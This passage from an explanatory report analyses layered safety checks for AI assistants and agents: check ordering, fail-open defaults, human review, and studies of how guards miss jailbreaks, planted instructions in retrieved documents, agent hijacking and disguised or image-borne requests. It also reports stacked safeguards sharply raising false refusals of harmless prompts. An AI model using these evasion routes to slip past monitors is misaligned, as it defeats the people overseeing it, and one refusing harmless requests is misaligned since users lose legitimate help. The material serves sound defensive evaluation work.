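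Pereira describes how DoorDash grades its response using several scores. Its precise model rates each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. In the first version, the courier could cancel the order if a customer's message scored at least 4 in two categories.

*NEXUS* (2026) uses a risk score to choose between blocking an agent's plan and asking the user to confirm it. The score depends partly on whether the plan contains irreversible steps, and it decides the outcome when exactly one critical rule has fired. Using the score raised the system's accuracy in choosing among four responses by 27 percentage points, but the system still chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time on a small held-out part of a set of 428 synthetic cases.

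Verdicts can also affect how strict later checks are. In the system of Huang and colleagues, each check reports its confidence, and if the confidence is below a limit, a person makes the decision. The limit is 0.5 in the standard mode and 0.7 or 0.8 in the more cautious modes. The system switches to a more cautious mode if, for example, severity rises from one stage to the next, two serious problems occur close together, or a person has just overruled a check. A suspicious search in the council assistant's plan could therefore send a borderline page to a council officer, even though the same page would pass in another task.

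A more formal method keeps a running probability of harm and updates it after each check. *Belief at Risk* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents in finance. With only two possibilities, harmful and harmless, it becomes

new odds = old odds × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*η*,

where *q* is the probability of harm that a language model assigns to the latest evidence. The exponent *η* says how far to trust the model, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (take it at face value).

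Suppose the estimate for the council's task is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the check on the plan then gives a probability of 80 per cent. With full trust, the odds rise fourfold and the estimate becomes 31 per cent. With *η* = 0.5, the odds double and the estimate becomes 18 per cent. If the check on a retrieved page also gives 80 per cent, the estimate rises to 64 per cent with full trust and 31 per cent with *η* = 0.5. Multiplying the odds after each check treats the verdicts as independent evidence. If both checks have reacted to the same phrase, the system has counted it twice, which is a reason to keep *η* well below 1.

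A running risk score suits harm that builds up over several messages. In the simulated conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the score stayed low for a harmless user and rose with each fragment when a user split a harmful request across messages. When the user instead wore down the model's refusals, the score rose only after enough turns for the system to detect the change.

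### The order of the checks

Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* documents the fixed order in which one commercial product runs its safeguards:

1. A filter for keywords and text patterns.
2. Masking of personal data in the incoming text.
3. The operator's own checks.
4. A judge for new tool results.
5. A judge for the user's message.
6. The main model.
7. Masking or unmasking of personal data in the response.
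8. The operator's own checks on the response.
9. A judge for any tool call the model proposes.
10. A judge for the answer in ordinary language.

The keyword filter costs almost nothing, so it runs before the judges and the main model.

The filter also reads the text before masking, because masking can replace names and addresses with placeholders, and those details can matter. For example, a message that contains a threat and a neighbour's address looks less specific once the address is gone. The product's own judges run after masking, which limits how much personal data leaves the system but gives the judges less information. On the output side, the answer judge runs last, after any earlier step has altered the response.

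The documented order also has a gap that would affect the council's newsletter. The answer judge skips tool calls, so it would not check an email that the model sends through a tool. The tool-call judge would check the call, but its default criteria are whether the call is within the application's scope and whether its arguments contain dangerous values, such as database commands. Neither criterion covers insults or a false burglary figure in the email, so the council would have to add a criterion or a check of its own.

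Running checks in parallel saves time, because the user waits only for the slowest. Three checks of 0.2, 0.4 and 1 second take 1.6 seconds in sequence and 1 second in parallel. The operator then usually pays for all three, even if the cheapest would have blocked the request. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends running independent checks in parallel if they wait on outside services, but warns against it when a check changes the input. The result could then depend on which operation finishes first. If masking and a hate-speech check start together, the hate-speech check may read the original text one time and the masked text the next.

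### When a check gives no verdict

A check can time out, crash or return something unusable. The operator then has to choose between failing open, which lets the content through, and failing closed, which blocks it. Products have different defaults:

| Product | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | The answer arrives unfiltered, with an error message in the filter results |
| LiteLLM with the Cygnal check | The request proceeds, and the log records that the check failed to respond |
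| LangWatch | The system refuses the request |
| Fiddler | The system blocks the request if it cannot reach the service, but lets it through if a check inside the service fails |

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to check for the error message, because an application that ignores it will treat an unfiltered answer like any other. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* also counts a malformed reply, such as a score above 1, as a failed check. Fiddler has a separate setting for each kind of failure, so a system may still fail open if the operator changes only one.

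Failing open can cancel much of the benefit of using several checks. Suppose two checks have a joint miss rate of 1 per cent, but both depend on a service that is down 2 per cent of the time. If the system fails open, it misses everything during outages, so the overall miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or almost 3 per cent. Attackers may also be able to cause failures, for instance by sending very long texts that make a check time out. If the system fails closed, the same outages would block about 20,000 of every million requests, nearly all of them harmless.

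The choice should depend on what the assistant will do next. The council's assistant could answer a question about bin collections during an outage but hold an email to 6,000 residents until the checks are working. For cases in between, it could switch to a simpler check on its own server. Streaming leaves very little time to wait for a check. LangWatch allows up to 5 seconds for a complete request or response but only 50 milliseconds for a chunk of a streamed answer.

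Decision rules also need to specify how to count missing votes. With 14 judges, "reject if four object" and "accept if eleven approve" are equivalent when everyone votes. When some judges return nothing, the first rule counts the missing votes as approvals and the second counts them as objections. In *Beyond Consensus*, a rule that defaulted to "invalid" on missing data did much worse because few outputs were invalid.

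### Human review and logs

People can resolve cases that the checks cannot, but their time is limited. If a reviewer takes two minutes per case, reviewing everything that the majority rule blocked in the million-request example would take about 70 hours. Under the veto, it would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Sending reviewers only the cases in which one check objected and two did not would barely help, because there would be about 57,700 of them, of which only 96 would be harmful. At that scale, it is better to use a more expensive model to settle disagreements between the checks.

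The operator should therefore set the escalation threshold according to how many cases reviewers can handle. Reviewers should take cases in order of severity and possible consequences. According to Pereira, DoorDash sends severe or repeated offences to human safety agents, who can suspend or remove an account. The system also needs a default for when the queue is full, as it does for an outage. Holding the newsletter for a day does little harm, but a resident who has to wait that long for an answer to a simple question will probably give up.

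New checks can first run without blocking requests. Databricks offers a dry-run mode that records a check's verdict without enforcing it. TrueFoundry suggests starting this way, then blocking violations but letting requests through if the check itself hits an error. It suggests blocking on errors as well only where the operator needs strict compliance. Logs from the first stage show how many requests the new check would have blocked, and people can review a sample to estimate how many of those were harmless.

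To be useful, a log has to record the result of each check separately, including failures, along with the time and computing the check used. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* shows how much time and computing checks can use even for a short exchange. In its example, a customer asks how quickly the company can resolve a complaint, and the assistant replies, "You are stupid." Three input checks pass the question, and an output check blocks the reply. The checks take 1.8 seconds and four model calls, which use almost 30,000 tokens in total.

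The configuration in that example has a second output check, but the log contains no verdict from it. Stopping at the first objection saves money, but the operator then cannot tell whether the remaining checks would have caught the same case. The operator needs those verdicts to calculate the correlation in the two-check formula, and can collect them by running every check on a set of labelled test cases, even after one has objected.

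## What each added check contributed in staged tests

Researchers measure what a check adds by running the same requests through a system with the check on and then off. The result depends on the quality of the check, which other checks are running, where the harm enters the system, and how many of the requests the model would have refused anyway.

### Four guards on a research assistant

In a test that closely resembles the council's case, Huang and colleagues added safeguards called DeepResearchGuard to an open-source assistant that plans up to three searches. The input guard checks the request, the plan guard checks the plan, the research guard checks the sources, and the output guard checks the report.

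The input guard stops the task if it finds hate, misinformation, sexual content or help with crime (severity 3). It repairs less serious problems, such as profanity or attempts to obtain private data (severity 2) and garbled or badly formatted text (severity 1). The output guard applies the same categories to the report. The plan guard rejects a plan that breaks safety policy, ignores the user's instructions or invents facts, and repairs one with weak reasoning or vague steps.

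The test set contains 828 queries: 319 at severity 3, 170 at severity 2, 139 at severity 1, and 200 that are harmless, though some of these are worded like attacks. The researchers switched on the guards one after another, using OpenAI's o4-mini as both the main model and the guard. They define defence success as the share of risky queries that a guard intercepts or repairs, or that the assistant refuses when it has no guards.

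| Guards in use | Defence success | False refusals | Average tokens used by the newest guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% | – |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% | 1,568 |
| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% | 2,524 |
| Input, plan and research | 50.1% | 6.8% | 9,751 |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% | 5,134 |

The input guard accounts for 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained and uses only 8 per cent of the guards' tokens. The research guard uses about half the tokens and adds 1.7 points. With all four guards, an average query takes 8 minutes instead of 3.

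Using a stronger model for the guards helped about as much as adding more guards. When Huang and colleagues kept o4-mini as the main model but used GPT-5 for all four guards, defence success rose 8.8 points, from 53.7 to 62.5 per cent, which is about what the plan, research and output guards had added in total. The guards helped less when the main model was stronger. With GPT-5 as the main model and o4-mini as the guard, they raised defence success by 10 points, from 47.3 to 57.4 per cent.

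Human review accounts for almost none of these gains. In the o4-mini test, uncertainty in the guards' judgments triggered human review 94 times, but reviewers disagreed with a guard only once or twice in each run of the test set.

### What the percentages count

The reported percentages don't fit the researchers' definitions, under which 46 per cent of risky queries got past all four guards. The false refusal rate without guards is 13.73 per cent, but a share of 200 harmless queries has to be a multiple of 0.5 per cent. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of cases out of 830, almost the size of the entire test set.

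If Huang and colleagues calculated their percentages from all the queries, risky and harmless, the full system dealt with about 446 of the 628 risky ones (71 per cent) and wrongly refused about 54 of the 200 harmless ones (27 per cent). The defence would then be more effective than the table indicates, but its false refusal rate would be much higher. The input guard's reported miss rate of 36 per cent supports this reading. At that rate, the guard alone should catch 64 per cent of risky queries, but the table gives only 45 per cent. Dividing by the 628 risky queries instead gives 60 per cent, which is closer.

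On either reading, not all "risky" queries are harmful. More than a fifth are only garbled or badly formatted, and failing to repair one counts as much as failing to stop a request for hate speech.

The fall in false refusals also needs an explanation, because an extra check normally causes more of them. The input guard may have reworded harmless queries that the main model would otherwise have refused. But the researchers define false refusals as those "by the guard or the baseline", so the count for the guarded runs may leave out some refusals by the main model.

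### Why the first guard gets the most credit

Huang and colleagues added the guards in only one order, so the input guard gets credit for every case it stops, even those a later guard would have caught. Suppose an input guard and an output guard each catch 45 of 100 harmful requests, and 40 of these are the same. Together they catch 50. Whichever guard the researchers add first appears to contribute 45, and the other appears to contribute 5.

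A fair comparison of two guards needs four runs: neither guard, each one alone, and both. Four guards have 16 possible combinations, and Huang and colleagues tested five of them. They did not test the output guard alone, so their results don't show whether one good output check would be enough. They suggest keeping only the input and output guards when speed matters, but they did not test that combination either.

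The output guard in this test was weak. Of the reports that another model had deliberately corrupted, o4-mini missed 61 per cent and GPT-4o missed 41 per cent. An output-only version would probably have done poorly with o4-mini, but that would be little evidence about how a system with a strong exchange check would perform.

The choice of test cases also favours the input guard, because the problem in the 828 queries is nearly always in the request. The plan guard added just 3.4 points on those queries, although it missed only 10 per cent of flawed plans in separate tests. Huang and colleagues had another model corrupt the plans and reports for the separate tests because they found that the assistant did not reliably produce harmful ones by itself. The council resident's request is harmless, so an input guard would contribute nothing in that case. The research guard would matter much more,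 but with o4-mini it detected a planted malicious source in only 12 per cent of tests, a serious weakness if the source contains a false claim.

The same uncertainty affects *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which reports that input checks detected 93.1 per cent of jailbreaks and the whole system detected 93.9 per cent. The output side added 0.8 points, but only 6.9 per cent of the attacks were left for it to catch, and it caught about one in nine of those. The two totals don't show how many attacks it would have caught alone.

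Testing each safeguard separately can show whether one of them provides most of the protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against fluently written attacks. A guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 3 per cent, while five of the other six made no clear difference. With the guard model in place, the other six together could stop at most the remaining 3 per cent of attacks.

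### Five checkpoints with a shared memory

In *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) tested a system with only its last check. The full system answers questions using retrieved text and images, and GPT-4o checks the question, the assistant's choice of action, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the answer. At each of these five checkpoints, GPT-4o approves the material, cleans it or refuses to continue.

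The guard also keeps a written note of its suspicions:

new note = *f*(old note, new material),

where *f* is one call to the guard model. The note does the same job as the running probability in *Belief at Risk*, but it can also record why something looked suspicious. Its length is limited, so the amount of text the guard has to read grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. If the guard reread the whole history each time, the amount would grow with the square of that number.

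The researchers tested four versions on documents containing planted instructions. Their full set has 10,943 such cases.

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| No checks | 76.5% |
| Five checks without the note | 56.7% |
| Final check only, with the note | 43.9% |
| Five checks with the note | 30.3% |

Keeping only the final check raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points, from 30.3 to 43.9 per cent. Removing the note from all five checks raised it by 26.4 points. This is direct evidence that earlier checks can stop attacks that a final check misses, at least when the attack is in a retrieved document and the checks can share their findings.

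The experiment did not measure the final check alone without the note. Singh and colleagues inferred an attack success rate of 56.7 per cent for it, the same as for five checks without the note, by assuming that identical checks catch and miss exactly the same cases. In their published procedure, the note is blank at the start of each query, so a lone final check has no earlier suspicions to draw on and should do about as well with the note as without it. Yet the measured rate with the note is 12.8 points lower than the inferred rate without it. Asking the model to write a note may itself improve its judgement, or the inferred figure may be wrong.

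The absolute rates are also uncertain. The table shows 30.3 per cent attack success for the full system, but Singh and colleagues report 15.7 per cent in their main results for the same kind of attack with the same main model. They do not explain the difference. In the test behind the table, the full system refused to continue only 42 times. If that test covered all 10,943 cases, nearly all the protection came from cleaning the material.

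More checks didn't help much when an attack looked like ordinary work. Some attacks gave the assistant a plausible reason to choose the wrong tool, and the full system reduced their success rate only from 82.1 to 63.5 per cent. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed rules about permitted tools for such cases.

On 100 ordinary questions, the five checks increased the average response time from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds. Answers stayed equally relevant, but the researchers measured relevance on plain factual questions and did not report a false refusal rate. The checks could have a worse effect on residents who ask about crime or minorities.

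### Checks on hijacked agents

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Meta uses for its own agents. PromptGuard 2, a successor to the small Prompt Guard classifier, scans text from users and tools for attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request. CodeShield looks for insecure patterns in code the agent writes.

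The main test used AgentDojo, which simulates attempts to hijack agents. Without safeguards, 17.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports a success rate of 7.5 per cent with PromptGuard 2 alone, and Chennabasappa and colleagues report 1.75 per cent with PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together. On these figures, AlignmentCheck stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that PromptGuard 2 let through. This is good evidence that checking an agent's behaviour can catch attacks that checking incoming text misses.

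The exact contribution depends on how strictly PromptGuard 2 was set. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the work, gives an attack success rate of 3.3 per cent for PromptGuard 2 in a comparison with competing classifiers, probably at a different threshold. At that rate, AlignmentCheck would have stopped only about half of the attacks that got past PromptGuard 2.

With PromptGuard 2 in place, 7.5 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded, more than 40 per cent of the number that succeeded without it. On Meta's private data, PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5 per cent of attacks with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and AlignmentCheck detected 83 per cent with a 2.5 per cent false alarm rate. Someone choosing a single check from the private-data figures alone would probably pick PromptGuard 2 and expect it to stop nearly all attacks.

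*MAS-Guard* also tests its parts separately. On the Agent Security Bench, 15.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against its specialised local guard, which inspects each input, tool call and tool result, compared with 36.6 per cent against a check that uses broader policies about the agents' tasks and roles. The local guard's advantage was larger for attacks that falsely announce that a task is complete, at 17.0 against 63.2 per cent.

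These tests concern agents that an attacker tricks into doing something other than what the user asked. The abusive post in the council's case contains no instruction, and an assistant that repeats the post's burglary figure is still doing what the resident asked. PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck could therefore both work perfectly and still let the false figure through.

### What happens when a check is switched off

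If other parts of the system rely on a check's verdict, testers who switch that check off have to choose what replaces the verdict. With the judge in a cascade switched off, the system could allow every case that the screen escalates, block them all, or use the screen's best guess. The judge's apparent contribution depends on this choice.

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) tested a layered safeguard for tool calls and found that switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on the definition of "off". Of 19 layered defences in the paper's sample, 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution.

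The paper also recommends replacing the stage with a constant verdict, so that the judge allows everything in one run and blocks everything in another. If a request gets the same final result both times, the judge's verdict cannot affect it. The number of requests with different results therefore limits how much a better judge could change. In the system tested, few requests had different results, and correcting a fault in the stage or replacing it with a much stronger classifier made little difference to the output. An operator who ran this test before making either change would know that the money was better spent elsewhere.

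### Refusals by the guard and by the model

Because the model refuses some requests itself, a test that counts only refusals can credit the guard with the model's work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When their guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never calls the model. They can therefore count the guard's refusals by looking for that exact message, and the other refusals come from the model:

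guard's share = guard's refusals / (guard's refusals + model's refusals).

Researchers tested WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In one set of tests, the attacker disguised the requests as programming tasks or formal logic. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45 per cent of the requests stopped.

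The share rose to 99 per cent when the researchers gave the guard the original request, while the model still received the disguised version. A deployed guard could not see the original request. When the researchers instead put the request in an image, the guard received only a line of text telling the model to answer the question in the image. The guard blocked nothing, so its share fell to zero.

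The effect on harmful answers was just as large:

| Model and disguise | Harmful answers without a guard | Guard reads the disguised request | Guard reads the original request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3, programming task | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3, formal logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral, programming task | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral, formal logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

The guard reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points with the text an attacker would really send, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. It reduced them by 38 to 59 points with the cleaner text, between 2.5 and 6 times as much.

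An evaluator can make this mistake without noticing, because test data often store the original request beside the disguised one and the software may pass the wrong version to the guard. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test programs and one benchmark and found that several made the error easy. They found no other published result that the error had inflated, so it is a known risk but has not been shown to be common in the field.

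Even an accurate count of the guard's blocks overstates its benefit. In the first row of the table, the guard blocked 28 requests, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 9. Without the guard, the model would have refused most of the other requests or failed to give a harmful answer. The guard's share of refusals therefore cannot replace a comparison of results with and without the guard.

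Images gave the clearest example. When the harmful requests were in images, InternVL3 refused all 100 behind a guard that reads images and 91 behind a text-only guard. The image-reading guard produced 99 of the refusals and the text-only guard produced none, even though the totals were close. With Pixtral, which often answers such requests, attack success was 60 per cent without a guard, 2 per cent with the image-reading guard, and 59 or 61 per cent with text-only guards. An operator might therefore not discover that a text-only guard was failing to block these requests until they replaced a cautious main model with a more compliant one.

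People who test a commercial chatbot from outside usually can't run it without its safeguards. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, had to infer the stages from the replies of three chatbots. Severity-weighted attack success was 13 per cent for attacks aimed at literal input checks and 72 to 79 per cent for those aimed at output stages. An operator can get better evidence by logging which component produced each refusal, then sending the blocked test requests to the main model without the guard and counting how many receive a harmful answer.

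## Whether the checks fail on the same cases

The two-check formula depends on how often both checks miss the same case, which an operator cannot measure by testing each check alone. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical systems safer by writing several versions of the same program. Two studies from 2026 directly measured the overlap for checks on AI systems.

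### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from a single specification. Each program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

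Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial runs before it entered the experiment. All of them then ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

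The students had worked separately, but the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

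Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The agents used models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 predicted. Many of the programs made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

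Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members shared a mistake, which voting could not correct.

### Seven safeguards around one model

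*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the study in which one guard model provided nearly all the protection, also examined whether its seven safeguards fail together. The other six were:

- a perplexity filter;
- a filter for odd tokens;
- two probes of the main model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer;
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a procedure that runs several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse.

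The researchers mainly used Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the work on the more cautious Llama 2. They used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack, tailored to the safeguard in place, that searched for wording to get past it.

The study separately examines whether the same harmful requests get through when the attacker rewrites them for each safeguard, whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt, and how much gets through when all the safeguards run together. The answers can differ. For example, a prompt only has to be fluent to get past a perplexity filter, but fluency does not help it get past a guard model. An attacker might therefore defeat each safeguard separately without having a single prompt that defeats both.

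On the same requests, the correlations between the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62. Only five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards exceeded that figure, by 0.03 at most. Most of the apparent overlap therefore comes from the requests, because the attack succeeds often on some and seldom on others, whichever safeguard is present.

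The researchers ran each safeguard on the same 800 prompts from the attack. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts, a correlation of 1, because neither blocked any of the 800. Both passed on whatever Vicuna wrote. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts.

The table shows the results of running the attack against several safeguards at once. In the prediction, a request counts as getting through only if it got past every safeguard in the set when each was tested separately. With no safeguards, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded.

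| Safeguards in use | Predicted attack success | Best single safeguard | Measured together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Perplexity filter and odd-token filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Odd-token filter and scrambled copies | 59% | 65% | 66% |

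None of the four pairs stopped more than its better member alone. All six safeguards together improved on the best single one by about 7 percentage points, less than half the gain expected from the separate tests. On Llama 2, the six together did no better than the best one alone, at 6.3 against 5.3 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the predictions were too low because the safeguards interact, but chance probably explains part of the gap. The attack succeeds on different requests from run to run, and the prediction for six safeguards includes only requests on which six separate searches all succeeded. The two text filters blocked almost none of the attack prompts, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the prediction for the pair was still 7 points too low. The two-check formula implies that two runs against Vicuna with no safeguards would both succeed on only about 67 per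 cent of requests, although each succeeds on 74 per cent. Separate tests can therefore understate what gets through even when the safeguards do not affect one another.

Interaction between the safeguards better explains the false refusals. The researchers ran all seven safeguards together on 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. When each safeguard was tested alone, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of these prompts. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone, and the gap was the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change how the main model responds. The instruction makes Vicuna more cautious, and a vote among scrambled copies of the prompt can turn that caution into a refusal. The full set of safeguards answered only two of 400 other harmless prompts that sound risky.

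The full set let through 7 of 300 attacks and the guard model alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be chance. But the full set refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, while the guard model alone refused 26. On this evidence, an operator would do much better to run the guard model alone.

The results were different when the researchers tried an attack in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own request. This attack succeeded against the guard model 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the earlier attack, even though it tried about 24 candidate prompts per request and the earlier one tried about 720. It succeeded only 22 per cent of the time without any safeguard, so the guard's benefit appears to have been small. The instruction that encourages refusal had no effect on the earlier attack, but it reduced this one's success rate to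 7 per cent.

This reversal is a stronger argument for layers than any of the correlations, because a safeguard that adds nothing against one attacker may be the most useful one against the next. It also limits what an operator can conclude from any test, since the operator does not know which attacker will come. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that, on a set of clearly harmful requests, a pipeline that stopped every standard attack failed 71 per cent of the time against an attack designed for pipelines.

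### Rules and model judges

The safeguards around Vicuna mostly depended on the same main model or did very little. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared checks that work in quite different ways. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, and 560 of them should be blocked. A rule layer compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns. Four language models, three of them Claude models from Anthropic and one recorded as GPT-5.5, also judged each action. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks.

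| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two Claude judges, Opus and Haiku, missed the same action nearly five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Haiku caught only about half of the actions Opus missed. The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku, but it caught nearly nine-tenths of them.

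Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent layers. If *k* independent checks each have a miss rate of *g*, their joint miss rate is *g*ᵏ. Solving for *k* gives

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates. For two checks, that is the square root of their product. Independent checks score 2. Two equally accurate checks that miss exactly the same cases score 1, because the second adds nothing.

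For the two Claude judges, *g* is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052:

ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3.

For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125:

ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.1.

Two judges were therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers, and the rule layer with one judge was equivalent to about two. A score slightly above 2 means the checks missed the same cases slightly less often than chance would predict, but with only seven joint misses the difference is not meaningful.

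The measure can mislead when one check is much weaker than the other. Suppose one check misses 10 per cent of cases and another misses 90 per cent, including everything that the better one misses. The weaker check is useless, but the score is ln 0.1 / ln 0.3, or 1.9. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result:

lowest score = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(*g*).

For the two pairs in the table it is 1.00 and 1.06, so their scores are easy to interpret.

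All six pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the rule layer paired with each judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairings with the other four judges scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a reason to expect checks to fail on the same cases. Models from different companies usually have different safety training, but they still learn from much of the same public text. Two checks can also share an underlying model, a prompt, a method or a standard for judging content. Changing the supplier removes only some of these shared influences. A fixed rule uses an entirely different method from a language model, and a comparison with police records also uses a different standard.

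A check can fail independently of the others and still be weak. The rule layer missed 53 per cent of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud systems and similar technology, which its patterns did not cover. In such a domain, it still lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

Yang measured a check's contribution by counting the cases it caught after the others had failed. The result depends partly on a fourth verdict, "review", which refers the action to a person for a decision. If nobody is available to decide, the action has not really been stopped.

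| Checks in use | Missed out of 560, if "review" counts as caught | Missed out of 560, if "review" counts as missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| Three Claude judges and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Three Claude judges and the rule layer | 4 | 4 |
| All five | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 looks almost as useful as the rule layer if people handle the cases it refers to them, and much less useful if they don't. It gave the verdict "review" on 47 of the 560 actions, more often than any other check.

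Improving one check may not improve the whole system. Yang added a set of cloud-related patterns to the rule layer, which lowered its miss rate from 13.4 to 10.0 per cent. The combined system's results did not change, because any three of the judges had already caught every case that the new patterns caught. An operator who measured only the rule layer would have counted the change as a success.

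The rule layer's result may not be typical, for several reasons. The rules and the actions came from the same project, and its developers had added some of the rules after test cases exposed gaps. Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell commands from another team, and each missed most of them. On these commands, the rule layer's overlap with each judge was about halfway between independence and complete overlap, while the judges' overlap with one another was much closer to complete. An attacker who knew the rules' patterns could also phrase an action to avoid them. Yang concludes that the study detected no overlap between the rules and the judges on the main data, but did not establish that they are independent.

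### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Checks can miss the same cases without having any flaw in common, because some cases may simply be hard for every check. Ghanem sets out the mathematics, which goes back to work on software by Eckhardt and Lee. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that one check misses case *x*, and *b*(*x*) the probability that another misses it. Suppose the two make their errors independently on each individual case. Over all cases,

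joint miss rate = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose a fifth of all cases are hard, and two checks each independently miss half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 10 per cent of all cases. Both miss a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent, of all cases. If their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss only 1 per cent. These invented figures are almost the same as the real ones for the two Claude judges, so shared difficulty could account for their entire overlap.

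The remedy depends on why the checks fail on the same cases. If two judges share a blind spot, a different kind of check may well catch what they miss. If the text lacks the evidence needed to decide the case, as with the council's burglary figure, another check on the same text will not help much, even if it is designed very differently.

Both studies tried to estimate how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured the difficulty of a request by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguards. Difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the average correlation between the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna (83 per cent by another method), but only 34 per cent on Llama 2. Yang rated the difficulty of each action by how many of the other checks had missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending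 on which checks contributed to the rating and how the "review" verdicts were counted.

Yang's method cannot fully separate difficulty from shared blind spots. If all the judges share a blind spot, they all miss the same actions, and the method rates those actions as hard. Yang also tested one possible blind spot, commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. Two judges both missed these commands less often than other commands, though the number of cases was small. The part of the overlap that difficulty does not explain therefore has no known cause.

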